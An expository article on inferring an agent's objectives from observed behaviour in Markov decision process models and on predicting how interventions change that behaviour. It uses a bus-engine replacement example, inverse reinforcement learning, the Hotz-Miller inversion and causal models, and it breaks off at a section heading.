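# Inferring an agent's objectives and predicting the effects of interventions in Markov decision process models

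## What is an agent model built on a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices, where each choice brings an immediate payoff and also affects the situation the agent faces next. Engineers mostly use MDPs to work out what a machine should do. An observer can also use one to model an agent that is already acting, such as a driver picking routes, a firm deciding when to scrap equipment, or a program playing a game. The observer treats the agent as a planner, looks for an objective that would make its choices sensible, and uses that objective to predict what the agent would do if a price, a rule or a road were different.

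Economists and machine-learning researchers developed this idea separately. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two fields use nearly the same mathematics but different terms. Cognitive scientists also use the idea as a theory of how people work out what others want.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step the process is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with transition probability p(s′ | s, a). Later rewards are discounted, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A modeller can often meet this condition by adding information to the state, such as an engine's mileage. But adding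 variables increases the number of states, since a grid of N points along each of d dimensions has Nᵈ states.

The observer represents the agent's objective with a reward function. The reward values need not correspond to money or to any signal the agent receives.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a now and follows the policy only afterwards. For an agent that always does the best it can, values obey the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

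V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

Take a manager who looks after one bus. The engine is either good or worn, and each month the manager keeps it or replaces it. A good engine, if kept, earns 10 and has an even chance of turning into a worn one by next month. A worn engine earns 2 and stays worn. Replacing earns nothing that month but puts a good engine in the bus for the next. With a discount factor of 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short, the Bellman equation gives these action values:

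| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | 10 | Good or worn, even odds | 16 |
| Good | Replace | 0 | Good | 8 |
| Worn | Keep | 2 | Worn | 6 |
| Worn | Replace | 0 | Good | 8 |

So a good engine is worth 16 and a worn one 8. The top row checks out, since 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 8) = 16. To find these values, one can start with any guess, such as zero for both states, and apply the equation repeatedly. From zero, the guesses for the good engine rise through 10, 13, 14.5 and 15.25 towards 16, and those for the worn engine through 2, 5, 6.5 and 7.25 towards 8. Rawat and Rust explain that the method always works because each pass shrinks the distance to the solution by at least the factor γ, and there is only one solution.

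On the first pass, which counts only one month, keeping the worn engine looks better because 2 is greater than 0. Once the calculation includes a second month, replacing the engine is better. An observer who saw the manager replace the engine, but considered only the current month, would have to conclude that the manager prefers 0 to 2.

### Exact and noisy planners

The exactly optimal policy takes the action with the highest value in every state, so the manager keeps a good engine and replaces a worn one. Unless actions tie, it takes the same action every time a state recurs. It therefore fails as a model of real people. If the manager keeps a worn engine even once, the optimal policy assigns the whole record a probability of zero, and the observer cannot fit the model to it.

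The usual repair is the Boltzmann policy, which economists call logit and machine-learning researchers call softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β is the inverse temperature, which controls how closely the manager's choices follow value. At β = 0 the manager keeps or replaces the engine with equal probability. The manager replaces a worn engine with probability 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 2, and the policy approaches the optimal one as β grows further. Mistakes with larger losses are also rarer. At β = 1 the manager keeps a worn engine (a loss of 2) about one time in eight, but replaces a good engine (a loss of 8) only about one time in 3,000.

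Q can be defined in more than one way in this formula. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two definitions. Its Boltzmann-rational policy uses the action values of an optimal planner, as if the agent expected to make no further mistakes. Its maximal causal entropy policy uses "soft" action values, which account for noise in the agent's own later choices. For the worn engine at β = 1, the probability of replacing is 0.881 with the optimal values and 0.875 with the soft ones. The difference is small here, but it can grow where many later mistakes add up.

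There are competing explanations for the noise. Economists assume the manager knows things the observer does not, such as that a mechanic is on leave or that there is a spare engine in the yard. The observer models this private information as a random shock added to the value of each action, and the manager picks the action with the largest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the softmax formula gives the exact choice probabilities. Machine-learning researchers more often add an entropy term to the reward, which gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably.

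Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with soft action values and matching scales, both accounts yield the same policy and the same distribution over sequences of states and actions, so no amount of recorded behaviour can show which is right. Both also give the same forecast of how often the manager will replace engines. The difference may matter when asking what the manager would have done in a particular month if something had been different, because in the economists' account the manager had a reason that month, and that reason would still have been there.

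### The parts behind the behaviour

An observer's model of an agent has several parts that are useful to keep separate. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the true transition probabilities. The objective is the reward function. The agent's beliefs concern the current state and the transition probabilities, and they can be wrong. The planner model is the observer's assumption about how an objective and beliefs produce a policy, such as exact optimisation or a Boltzmann policy with a given β. The discount factor doesn't fit neatly into any of these parts, and economists often treat it as known in advance.

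An agent's observed behavior depends on all these parts together, and different combinations can produce the same behavior. If a manager mostly keeps worn engines, replacement may carry a hidden cost that makes its reward −4 instead of 0. Alternatively, the reward may be 0, but the manager may believe that only one replacement in four succeeds and the rest leave a worn engine in the bus. In both cases, the Bellman equation gives a value of 4 for keeping a worn engine and 3.33 for replacing it, and the values for a good engine also match. At any given β, the manager would therefore choose each action with the same probability in both cases.

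If the supplier guarantees that every replacement will work and both managers believe it, the doubtful manager will start replacing worn engines, but the cost-averse manager will still keep them. An observer who had recorded only the policy could not have predicted this difference, nor could one who had attributed the reluctance to the wrong part of the model.

Some models of how people infer each other's mental states separate desires from beliefs. Chris Baker and colleagues, in work from 2017 that Rawat and Rust discuss, treat the observed person as a planner who sees only part of the state and may act on false beliefs about the rest. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies this separation to models trained on agents' recorded paths, and reports separate tests of changing an agent's desires and changing its beliefs. Changing only the belief halfway along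 a path lowered the model's estimate for the agent's actual goal. The effect was small, averaging 0.024 over 237 episodes with agents outside the training data, but it was statistically significant for those agents.

### Writing the process as a causal model

Transition probabilities describe how often one state follows another. To answer questions about changing something, we also need to know which quantities determine which others. A structural causal model (SCM) specifies this. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) takes its definition of an SCM from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM has background variables, which nobody observes and which follow some probability distribution, and variables inside the model. Each variable inside the model has a function that computes its value from other variables and from the background variables.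 All the randomness comes from the background variables, so their values determine the values of all the others.

For an agent in an MDP, each step needs one equation for the agent and one for the world:

Aₜ = g(Sₜ, R, Nₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

R is the objective, and the function g contains the agent's beliefs and planner model. Nₜ is the choice noise, the unobserved factors that make the agent act differently on different occasions. Uₜ is the transition noise, which determines the next state from among the possible ones. In the bus example, Uₜ could be a random number between 0 and 1, where a kept engine wears out if the number is below 0.5, and Nₜ could be the pair of Gumbel shocks. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses the same state equation but omits the choice noise because its policies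 are deterministic. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives every action its own noise term, which is closer to what an observer of people needs.

An intervention is a change to the equations. Pearl's do-operator, written do(Aₜ = keep), replaces the equation for the action at time t with the fixed value "keep" and leaves the other equations and the noise distribution unchanged. The agent's objective no longer influences that month's action. An observer can also replace a whole function, for instance using a new f to represent a more durable engine, and leave the agent free to respond.

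Modelers usually also assume that choice noise and transition noise are independent. An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows what happens when some noise affects both the action and its outcome. A stock manager makes slips that affect the day's order and also directly affect the day's profit. On days when the store is empty and the manager chooses to order nothing, the chance of a profit is 0.1. If somebody forces the manager to order nothing on an empty-store day, the same equations give a chance of 0.82. The chances differ because choosing to order nothing is a sign that no slip occurred that day, whereas a forced decision carries no information about slips.

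With the equations in place, an observer can put three kinds of question to the model:

- A conditional question asks what is likely given what the observer has seen: this manager kept a worn engine last month, so how probable is a replacement this month?
- An interventional question asks what happens if somebody sets a variable or a mechanism from outside: how often will the manager replace engines if the price doubles?
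- A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a case already observed: this manager kept a worn engine in March, so would a discount that month have changed the decision?

*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that an MDP's transition probabilities are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Answering them also requires the functions and noise of a structural causal model (SCM), and many different SCMs can share the same transition probabilities.

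### Where the approach comes from

The oldest branch is inverse optimal control. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked under what conditions a given controller for a linear system is optimal for some cost function.

The manager with the bus is a simplified version of Harold Zurcher, who oversaw bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) modelled Zurcher's decisions. Daniel McFadden had already developed a theory of single choices with random shocks, and Rust extended it to choices that affect later ones. Researchers in the field that followed, dynamic discrete choice, mainly want to predict how people will respond to policies that have no close precedent.

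Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning with *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell and Andrew Ng defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The first use has dominated since. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to recommend better routes. In 2009, the psychologists Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum arrived at a similar method, modelling how people understand each other's actions as "inverse planning".

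The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar strategy in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) for predicting a person, an animal or a chess computer. The observer works out what beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act rationally on them. For Dennett, attributing a desire is justified if it predicts well, even if nobody finds the desire explicitly represented inside the agent. One can interpret an inferred reward function the same way. Unlike Dennett's strategy, which relies on the agent being rational, the planner model lets an observer specify how far, and in what way, the agent falls short of rationality.

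## How is an agent's objective inferred from its behaviour?

An observer infers an agent's objective by running the planning calculation in reverse. The observer starts with a record of states and actions, estimates the transition probabilities, fixes a discount factor and a planner model, and looks for reward functions that would explain the recorded actions. Usually many reward functions fit. The main methods differ in how much noise they allow in the agent's choices and in how they pick among the reward functions that fit. In their basic forms, they all assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and plans according to the planner model.

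### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume an exact planner. A reward function then fits a policy π if, in every state, the action that π prescribes is worth at least as much as any other action:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here Q assumes that the agent follows π from the next step on. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, so the immediate reward is the same on both sides and cancels. What remains, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation, is a comparison of where the actions lead:

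Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For a fixed policy, the values V are linear functions of the rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality. Linear programming can then search for rewards that satisfy all of them.

The same test works for the bus manager, whose rewards depend on the action as well as the state. The manager keeps good engines and replaces worn ones. Let replacement earn 0, and write g for the monthly reward from keeping a good engine and w for the reward from keeping a worn one. With a discount factor of 0.5, a good engine is worth 1.6g under this policy and a worn one 0.8g, and the inequalities reduce to g ≥ 0 and w ≤ 0.4g. The true rewards, g = 10 and w = 2, satisfy both. So do g = 10 and w = −100, under which keeping a worn engine would be far worse than replacing it.

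Setting g = w = 0 also fits the manager's behaviour. If every reward is zero, every policy has value zero, so no action is better than the one the manager took. This is true for any policy in any MDP, so a zero reward is consistent with all possible behaviour and can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell choose the one that maximises the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best actions, minus a penalty for large rewards. For the bus manager the total margin is 1.2g − w. Suppose the observer limits rewards to between −10 and 10 and sets the penalty to their total size times a weight. With a weight below 1, the best choice is g = 10 and w = −10. With a weight between 1 and 1.2, it is g = 10 and w = 0. With a weight above 1.2, both rewards are zero again. The manager's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so how bad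 a worn engine looks depends on the penalty weight the observer chose.

### A probability for every objective

An observer can also keep all the candidates and give each one a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), do this as follows:

1. Choose a prior, which is a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour.
2. For each reward function, compute the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded actions if the agent had that objective. Ramachandran and Amir use a Boltzmann policy with the action values of an optimal planner. They assume that the policy stays the same over time, so they can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions.
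3. Multiply prior by likelihood and rescale so that the results sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior.

Take a walker who is heading for either a station, A, or a market, B. At every corner the walker can step towards one or the other. If the goal is A, a step towards A has an action value 1 higher than the alternative, and if the goal is B, it has an action value 1 lower. With an inverse temperature β of 1, a walker with goal A steps towards A with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.731, and a walker with goal B does so with probability 0.269. The first probability is e (about 2.72) times the second, so each step towards A multiplies the odds of A by e. From even odds, the probability of A rises like this:

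| Steps towards A | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.953 | 0.998 |

The other columns show how much the conclusion depends on β. An observer who believes the walker is careful needs one step to reach the confidence that takes two steps at β = 1. The conclusion also depends on the prior. If the observer starts with odds of ten to one against A, the probability of A at β = 1 is only 0.42 after two steps and 0.67 after three. A step back towards B cancels one step towards A. If the observer had assumed that the walker plans exactly, the same step back would have given both goals a probability of zero.

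Modelling the agent as noisy also lets an observer distinguish zero reward from a goal. A Boltzmann planner with zero reward steps at random, so it takes three steps towards A with probability 0.125, compared with 0.391 for a walker whose goal is A. If the observer includes an aimless walker as a third candidate, with equal priors, the probability that the goal is A after three steps towards it is 0.73 instead of 0.95. It rises to 0.98 after ten such steps, because each one is more likely from a walker whose goal is A than from an aimless one.

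When every state has its own reward, the candidate reward functions form a continuous space, so the observer cannot list them. Ramachandran and Amir instead sample this space with a random walk. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the rewards. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over time, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A small change in rewards usually changes the optimal policy only slightly, so the algorithm can update the old policy rather than solve the MDP from scratch.

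The tests used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect agents, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The average of the reward functions sampled by the random walk was closer to the true reward function than the one Ng and Russell's method produced, and planning with this average lost less value.

Ramachandran and Amir match the prior to the problem. If most states probably earn nothing, they suggest a prior concentrated near zero. For tasks with a few goal states, they suggest one that favours very high and very low rewards. For adventure games, where similar situations tend to have similar rewards, they use a prior that links neighbouring states. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward function under one of the priors concentrated near zero, so the method's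 size penalty acts as that prior.

Even a uniform prior favours some policies over others before any data arrive, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. In the bus example, if replacement earns 0 and the observer draws g and w uniformly from between −1 and 1, the best policy is to replace only worn engines with probability 0.30 and only good engines with probability 0.19. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that make every policy the agent might show equally likely. They then average the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour, using a formula instead of a random walk, and plan with the average. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved that planning with the average reward minimises the expected loss over the posterior, at least while the environment stays the same.

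When the candidates are few but the environment is large, the observer can do the heavy computation in advance. Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Goal Recognition*, use standard reinforcement learning to train a set of action values for each candidate, then update the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step they observe. Their candidates differ in ability as well as in goals. They calculate the chance of success with the Elo formula from chess ratings, which gives an agent rated 400 points below a task's difficulty about a one in eleven chance. A weak agent might therefore avoid a difficult shortcut that a strong agent with the same goal would take. Mantik and colleagues report that recognising attributes such as ability can make goal inference more accurate.

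### Matching behaviour with maximum causal entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum entropy IRL, which starts from what the agent does on average. The observer describes each state and action by a few features, such as distance driven or tolls paid, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Many policies would produce the same average features as the recorded behaviour. The observer chooses the most random of these, meaning the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice would add a regularity that the averages do not support.

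The later "causal" version takes the entropy of each action given only what has happened so far, because an agent cannot react to future events. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

The policy that solves this problem is a softmax over soft action values, which satisfy a smoothed Bellman equation:

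V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The log-sum replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation and approaches that maximum as β grows. The observer guesses the feature weights, solves the log-sum equation, and computes the average features that the resulting policy would produce. The observer then lowers the weight of any feature that the policy produces more of than the record contains, raises the weight of any that it produces less of, and repeats until the averages match those in the record.

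For example, suppose the manager keeps the engine in 12.5 per cent of the months when it is worn, and the observer sets β to 1 and already knows that g is 10. A guess of w = 3 gives a policy that keeps worn engines 30 per cent of the time. The guess is too high, so the observer lowers it until the policy matches the record, at w = 2.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares this procedure with maximum likelihood, where the observer picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but with limited data they are sure to agree only if the transitions are deterministic, because random transitions affect the feature averages. When transitions are random, matching is easier to compute because its error function is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum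 that isn't the global one, while the likelihood can have several peaks.

They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Four times as many trajectories therefore roughly halve the error itself. The error measure largely discounts combinations of features that barely affect behaviour, so the estimates for those combinations may still be inaccurate.

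### From choice frequencies to values

Economists reached the softmax rule from the other direction, through random shocks that only the agent sees. Rust's method for bus engines tries one set of reward parameters after another and solves the whole planning problem each time. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to skip most of that work. They prove that, if the observer knows the distribution of the shocks, the probabilities of the actions in a state determine the differences between their values. With Gumbel shocks the relationship is simple:

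log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

The observer can estimate the left side by counting how often the agent chooses each action. A manager who replaces 87.5 per cent of worn engines chooses to replace them seven times as often as to keep them, so at β = 1 replacing a worn engine must be worth log 7, or about 1.95, more than keeping it.

Differences in value are not yet rewards. Caltech's *Hotz-Miller approach*, a set of lecture notes, fills in the remaining steps for a choice between two actions. The observer sets the reward of one action to zero in every state. The choice frequencies and the transition probabilities then determine all the other rewards. For the bus manager, let replacement be the action that earns 0, keep the discount factor at 0.5, and suppose the manager replaces a good engine once in 3,060 months:

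1. The softmax rule implies that V(s) = Q(s, replace) − log π(replace | s). Replacing a good engine earns nothing and leaves a good engine, so Q(good, replace) is half of V(good). Hence V(good) = 2 × log 3,060 = 16.05.
2. Replacing a worn engine also leaves a good one, so V(worn) = 8.03 − log 0.875 = 8.16.
3. Keeping a worn engine is worth 1.95 less than replacing it, or 6.08. Half of V(worn) comes from the future, which leaves a reward of 6.08 − 4.08 = 2.
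4. The same subtraction for a good engine gives 16.05 − 0.25 × 16.05 − 0.25 × 8.16 = 10.

These are the rewards that generated the behaviour, and the observer recovered them without solving the Bellman equation. But the first step relies on a very rare event, the replacement of a good engine. If the manager had replaced two good engines in those 3,060 months, the estimate of g would have fallen from 10 to about 9.1, and the estimate of w from 2 to about 1.65. If the manager had replaced none, the logarithm would have been undefined. Hotz and Miller discuss this problem of sparse data and suggest using information from similar states.

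The answer also assumes that the reward for replacement is zero. No amount of counting choices could check that assumption, because choices depend only on differences in value.

Hotz and Miller applied the method to married couples in the 1975 US National Fertility Survey, who could use no contraception, a temporary method or sterilisation. A couple's history of births creates a very large number of states, and Hotz and Miller judged that solving the full problem for each set of parameters would take too much computation. Sterilisation made the calculation much easier because later choices no longer affect births once a couple has chosen it, so the observer needs only the choice frequencies one period ahead. The method requires the observer to see every variable that affects the couple's choices, apart from the random shocks, and to have a sample that covers the histories a couple might reach.

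Maximum causal entropy IRL and the Hotz and Miller inversion use the same softmax rule over the same soft action values, but in opposite directions. Maximum causal entropy IRL computes choice probabilities from a guessed reward and compares them with the observed choices, while the inversion works back from the observed choices to the action values.

Neither field's methods can separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise using behaviour alone, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers usually set β to 1 and measure rewards in units of the noise. An inferred reward of 10 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and comparing two agents' inferred rewards can mislead if one agent is more erratic.

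*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) treats the economists' problem and the machine-learning problem as a single task of fitting rewards to recorded data. Rawat and Rust see particular promise in combining Hotz and Miller's two stages with temporal-difference learning, which estimates values from recorded transitions without a model of the transition probabilities. These combined methods can use neural networks when there are too many states to count the choices made in each one.

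### Inverse planning as a model of human judgement

People make this kind of inference all the time, and psychologists have tested whether they do it in a similar way. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) showed volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for a goal. Their model treated each alien as a Boltzmann planner that receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, and used Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

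In the first experiment, 16 people watched an alien move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

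Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule that considers only the latest step. These are the correlations between each model's output and the average human judgement, with cross-validation to guard against overfitting:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
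| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 is barely higher than the simple rule's 0.96, because all the models gave similar answers on most of the paths. Better evidence comes from a small group of paths on which the latest step fitted goals A and B equally well but the earlier steps did not. When the alien had walked around the wall and ignored a gap that led straight to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning models reproduced this difference, while the simple rule gave the two goals about equal ratings.

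In the third experiment, which is the closest to prediction, the simple rule and two of the three planning models did poorly. An observer who assumed one fixed goal always expected the direct route, and an observer who assumed changing goals expected more arbitrary changes. Only the model that allowed for a stop on the way generalised correctly to the new starting place. The choice of candidate objectives can therefore matter as much as the inference itself. No model was best in all three experiments, and Baker and colleagues could only suggest that people assume whichever type of goal suits the behaviour they see.

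The few participants came from one university's volunteer pool, and the experimenters had told them that the aliens were pursuing goals. The correlations also measure agreement with people's judgments, not whether those judgments were correct.

Later work has extended the method to social goals. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg used a grid where a red agent tries to reach a star in time and a blue agent can move boxes to help or block it. Their model infers what blue wants for red by inverting blue's planning. In the first of three experiments, its inferences correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements of whether blue meant to help or hinder.

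### Which observations help most

Some observations are much more informative about an agent's objective than others. When the shortest routes to two goals overlap, each step along the shared stretch is equally likely under both goals, so the odds between them do not change, however long the stretch is. In the mazes with a solid wall, for example, people gave goals A and B similar probabilities until the alien had passed the wall and turned towards one of them.

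An action is stronger evidence for a goal when it would be a larger mistake under the other goals. In the example of the walker, suppose one step towards A has an action value 3 higher than the alternative under goal A and 3 lower under goal B. That step alone raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.953, as much as three ordinary steps. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in people's judgements. Their participants were more willing to believe that an alien had meant to stop somewhere if the stop took it far out of its way, since a small detour could easily be a mistake. Passing up a shortcut is informative for the same reason, but only if the agent knew about the shortcut.

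Observing an agent from different starting points helps to distinguish a goal from a habit or an accident. Baker and colleagues describe someone who usually goes home from work by a fairly direct route. A single detour could have many explanations, but if the person also passes through the same place on the way home from a doctor's office or a meeting elsewhere, they probably mean to go there. In the third experiment, people grew more confident that a square was an intended stop as they saw more paths from different starting points pass through it. When the paths shared no such square, people did not infer a stop.

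Repeated observations of an agent in the same situation improve the estimate of how often it takes each action there, and so of the differences in value between those actions. Beyond some point, the observer learns more from seeing the agent in a new situation, such as a manager with a different supplier or a driver starting from the other side of town, than from another hundred records of the usual one.

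## How does an inferred objective predict what an intervention will do?

To predict how an agent will respond to an intervention, an observer changes the relevant part of the model and works out what the inferred objective implies in the new conditions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Infer the objective from the recorded behaviour, using a planner model and the transition probabilities that held at the time.
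2. Replace the part of the model that the intervention changes, such as a reward or a transition probability.
3. Keep everything else, including the rest of the objective, the discount factor and the distribution of the choice noise.
4. Re-plan, which means solving the Bellman equation again to get a new policy.
5. Simulate the new policy in the changed environment to find how often the agent will take each action.

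Suppose the bus company charges a permanent fee of 4 for every engine replacement, and the manager is again a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and optimal action values. The fee lowers the value of replacing a worn engine from 8 to 3.33 and the value of keeping it from 6 to 4, so the probability of replacement falls from 0.88 to 0.34.

The simulation in step 5 shows a smaller fall in replacements, from 32 to 20 per 100 months. The manager now keeps worn engines longer, so the bus has one in 60 per cent of months instead of 36 per cent, which gives the manager more chances to replace one.

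*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this procedure. The two environments share states, actions and rewards, but may differ in transition probabilities, discount factor and amount of noise. If an observer infers the reward first and then treats it as exact, any error in it carries over to the new plan. Hao and colleagues show that inferring the reward and planning together removes part of this error.

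### Five kinds of intervention

Interventions differ in which part of the model they replace. The table shows five of them applied to the bus manager, who normally replaces a worn engine with probability 0.88.

| Intervention | Example | What the observer replaces | Chance of replacing a worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing an action | The company bans replacement this month | The equation for this month's action | 0 this month, then 0.88 |
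| Moving the agent to another state | A mechanic swaps a good engine for a worn one | The current state | 0.88 |
| Changing transitions | Good engines wear out one month in ten, not one in two | The transition probabilities | 0.94 |
| Changing payoffs | Each replacement incurs a fee of 4 | The reward for replacing | 0.34 |
| Changing information | A supplier's guarantee convinces a manager who thought only one replacement in four would work | The agent's beliefs | 0.88, up from 0.34 |

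Forcing an action leaves nothing to predict about that action, but it may change the agent's other choices. If the manager learns a month ahead that the company will ban engine replacements for one month, the chance of replacing a worn engine before the ban rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

Moving the agent to a new state doesn't change its planning problem, so its old policy still applies. The observer needs the inferred objective only if the observed behavior doesn't show what the agent does in that state. Baker and colleagues gave participants this task when they asked them to predict an alien's route from a new starting place.

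A change in transitions can affect the agent's choices and how often it has to make them. With the more durable engine, the manager is more willing to replace a worn one, because the new engine will last longer. But replacements fall from 32 to 9 per 100 months, because fewer engines wear out. An observer who kept the old policy and changed only the transitions would also have predicted 9, so recomputing the policy sometimes makes little difference to the prediction.

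To model a change in payoffs, the observer must express it in the units of the inferred reward. The observer cannot add a $4,000 fee to the model without knowing how many dollars one unit of reward is worth.

Changing the agent's information can affect what it believes, as the guarantee does, or what it can observe when it chooses an action. Removing the gauge that shows engine wear, for example, would force the manager to treat good and worn engines the same way until some other sign of wear appeared.

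Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, give a more general classification. They prove that four operations are enough to build any causal intervention: fixing a variable, fixing the mechanism that determines a variable, adding a variable and removing one.

### Why copying the old policy fails

An observer who skips the inference and assumes that the agent will behave as before would predict a replacement probability of 0.88 for the fee of 4, instead of 0.34. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that economists were making this mistake when they used large statistical models to compare government policies. The equations in those models described how households and firms had responded to incomes, prices and taxes in the past. But people choose their responses to suit their circumstances, so a government that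 changes the circumstances also changes the responses. Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a different tax or monetary rule.

One of Lucas's examples is a household that spends a fixed share of its long-run income, which it estimates from a weighted average of past years' income. An equation that relates spending to past income describes this household well. If the government then announces a permanent income supplement, the household knows its long-run income has risen by the full amount and raises its spending at once. The equation's forecast rises only as the supplement enters the average of past incomes. If the discount factor is 0.95 and each earlier year counts 30 per cent less than the one after it, the equation predicts a third of the true increase in spending in the first year and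 84 per cent in the fifth.

The error can be much larger for temporary measures. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit for buying equipment would affect investment, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. Firms that know this have a strong reason to buy while the credit lasts, and Lucas calculated that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected a somewhat smaller ratio with more realistic delays.

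Re-planning improves on copying only if the observer has inferred the objective well enough. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared the two in random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations by an artificial expert, and the researchers measured how much value it lost in 1,000 environments with new transition probabilities. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, re-planning did slightly worse than copying, with a worst-case loss of 0.18 compared with 0.15 for copying. The expert's behaviour in that one environment had not determined parts of the reward that mattered in the new ones.

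When the demonstrations covered ten varied environments, the worst-case loss from re-planning fell to about 0.03. A method that learned a single policy from varied environments also did well, with a loss of 0.05. In a second test, where some training environments resembled each other much more than others, the single-policy method's loss was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the best re-planning method. These results favour re-planning when the observer has seen the agent in several environments. But they measure lost value rather than errors in predicted actions, and the expert was exactly the kind of noisy planner that the re-planning method assumed.

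### Predicting the demand for bus engines

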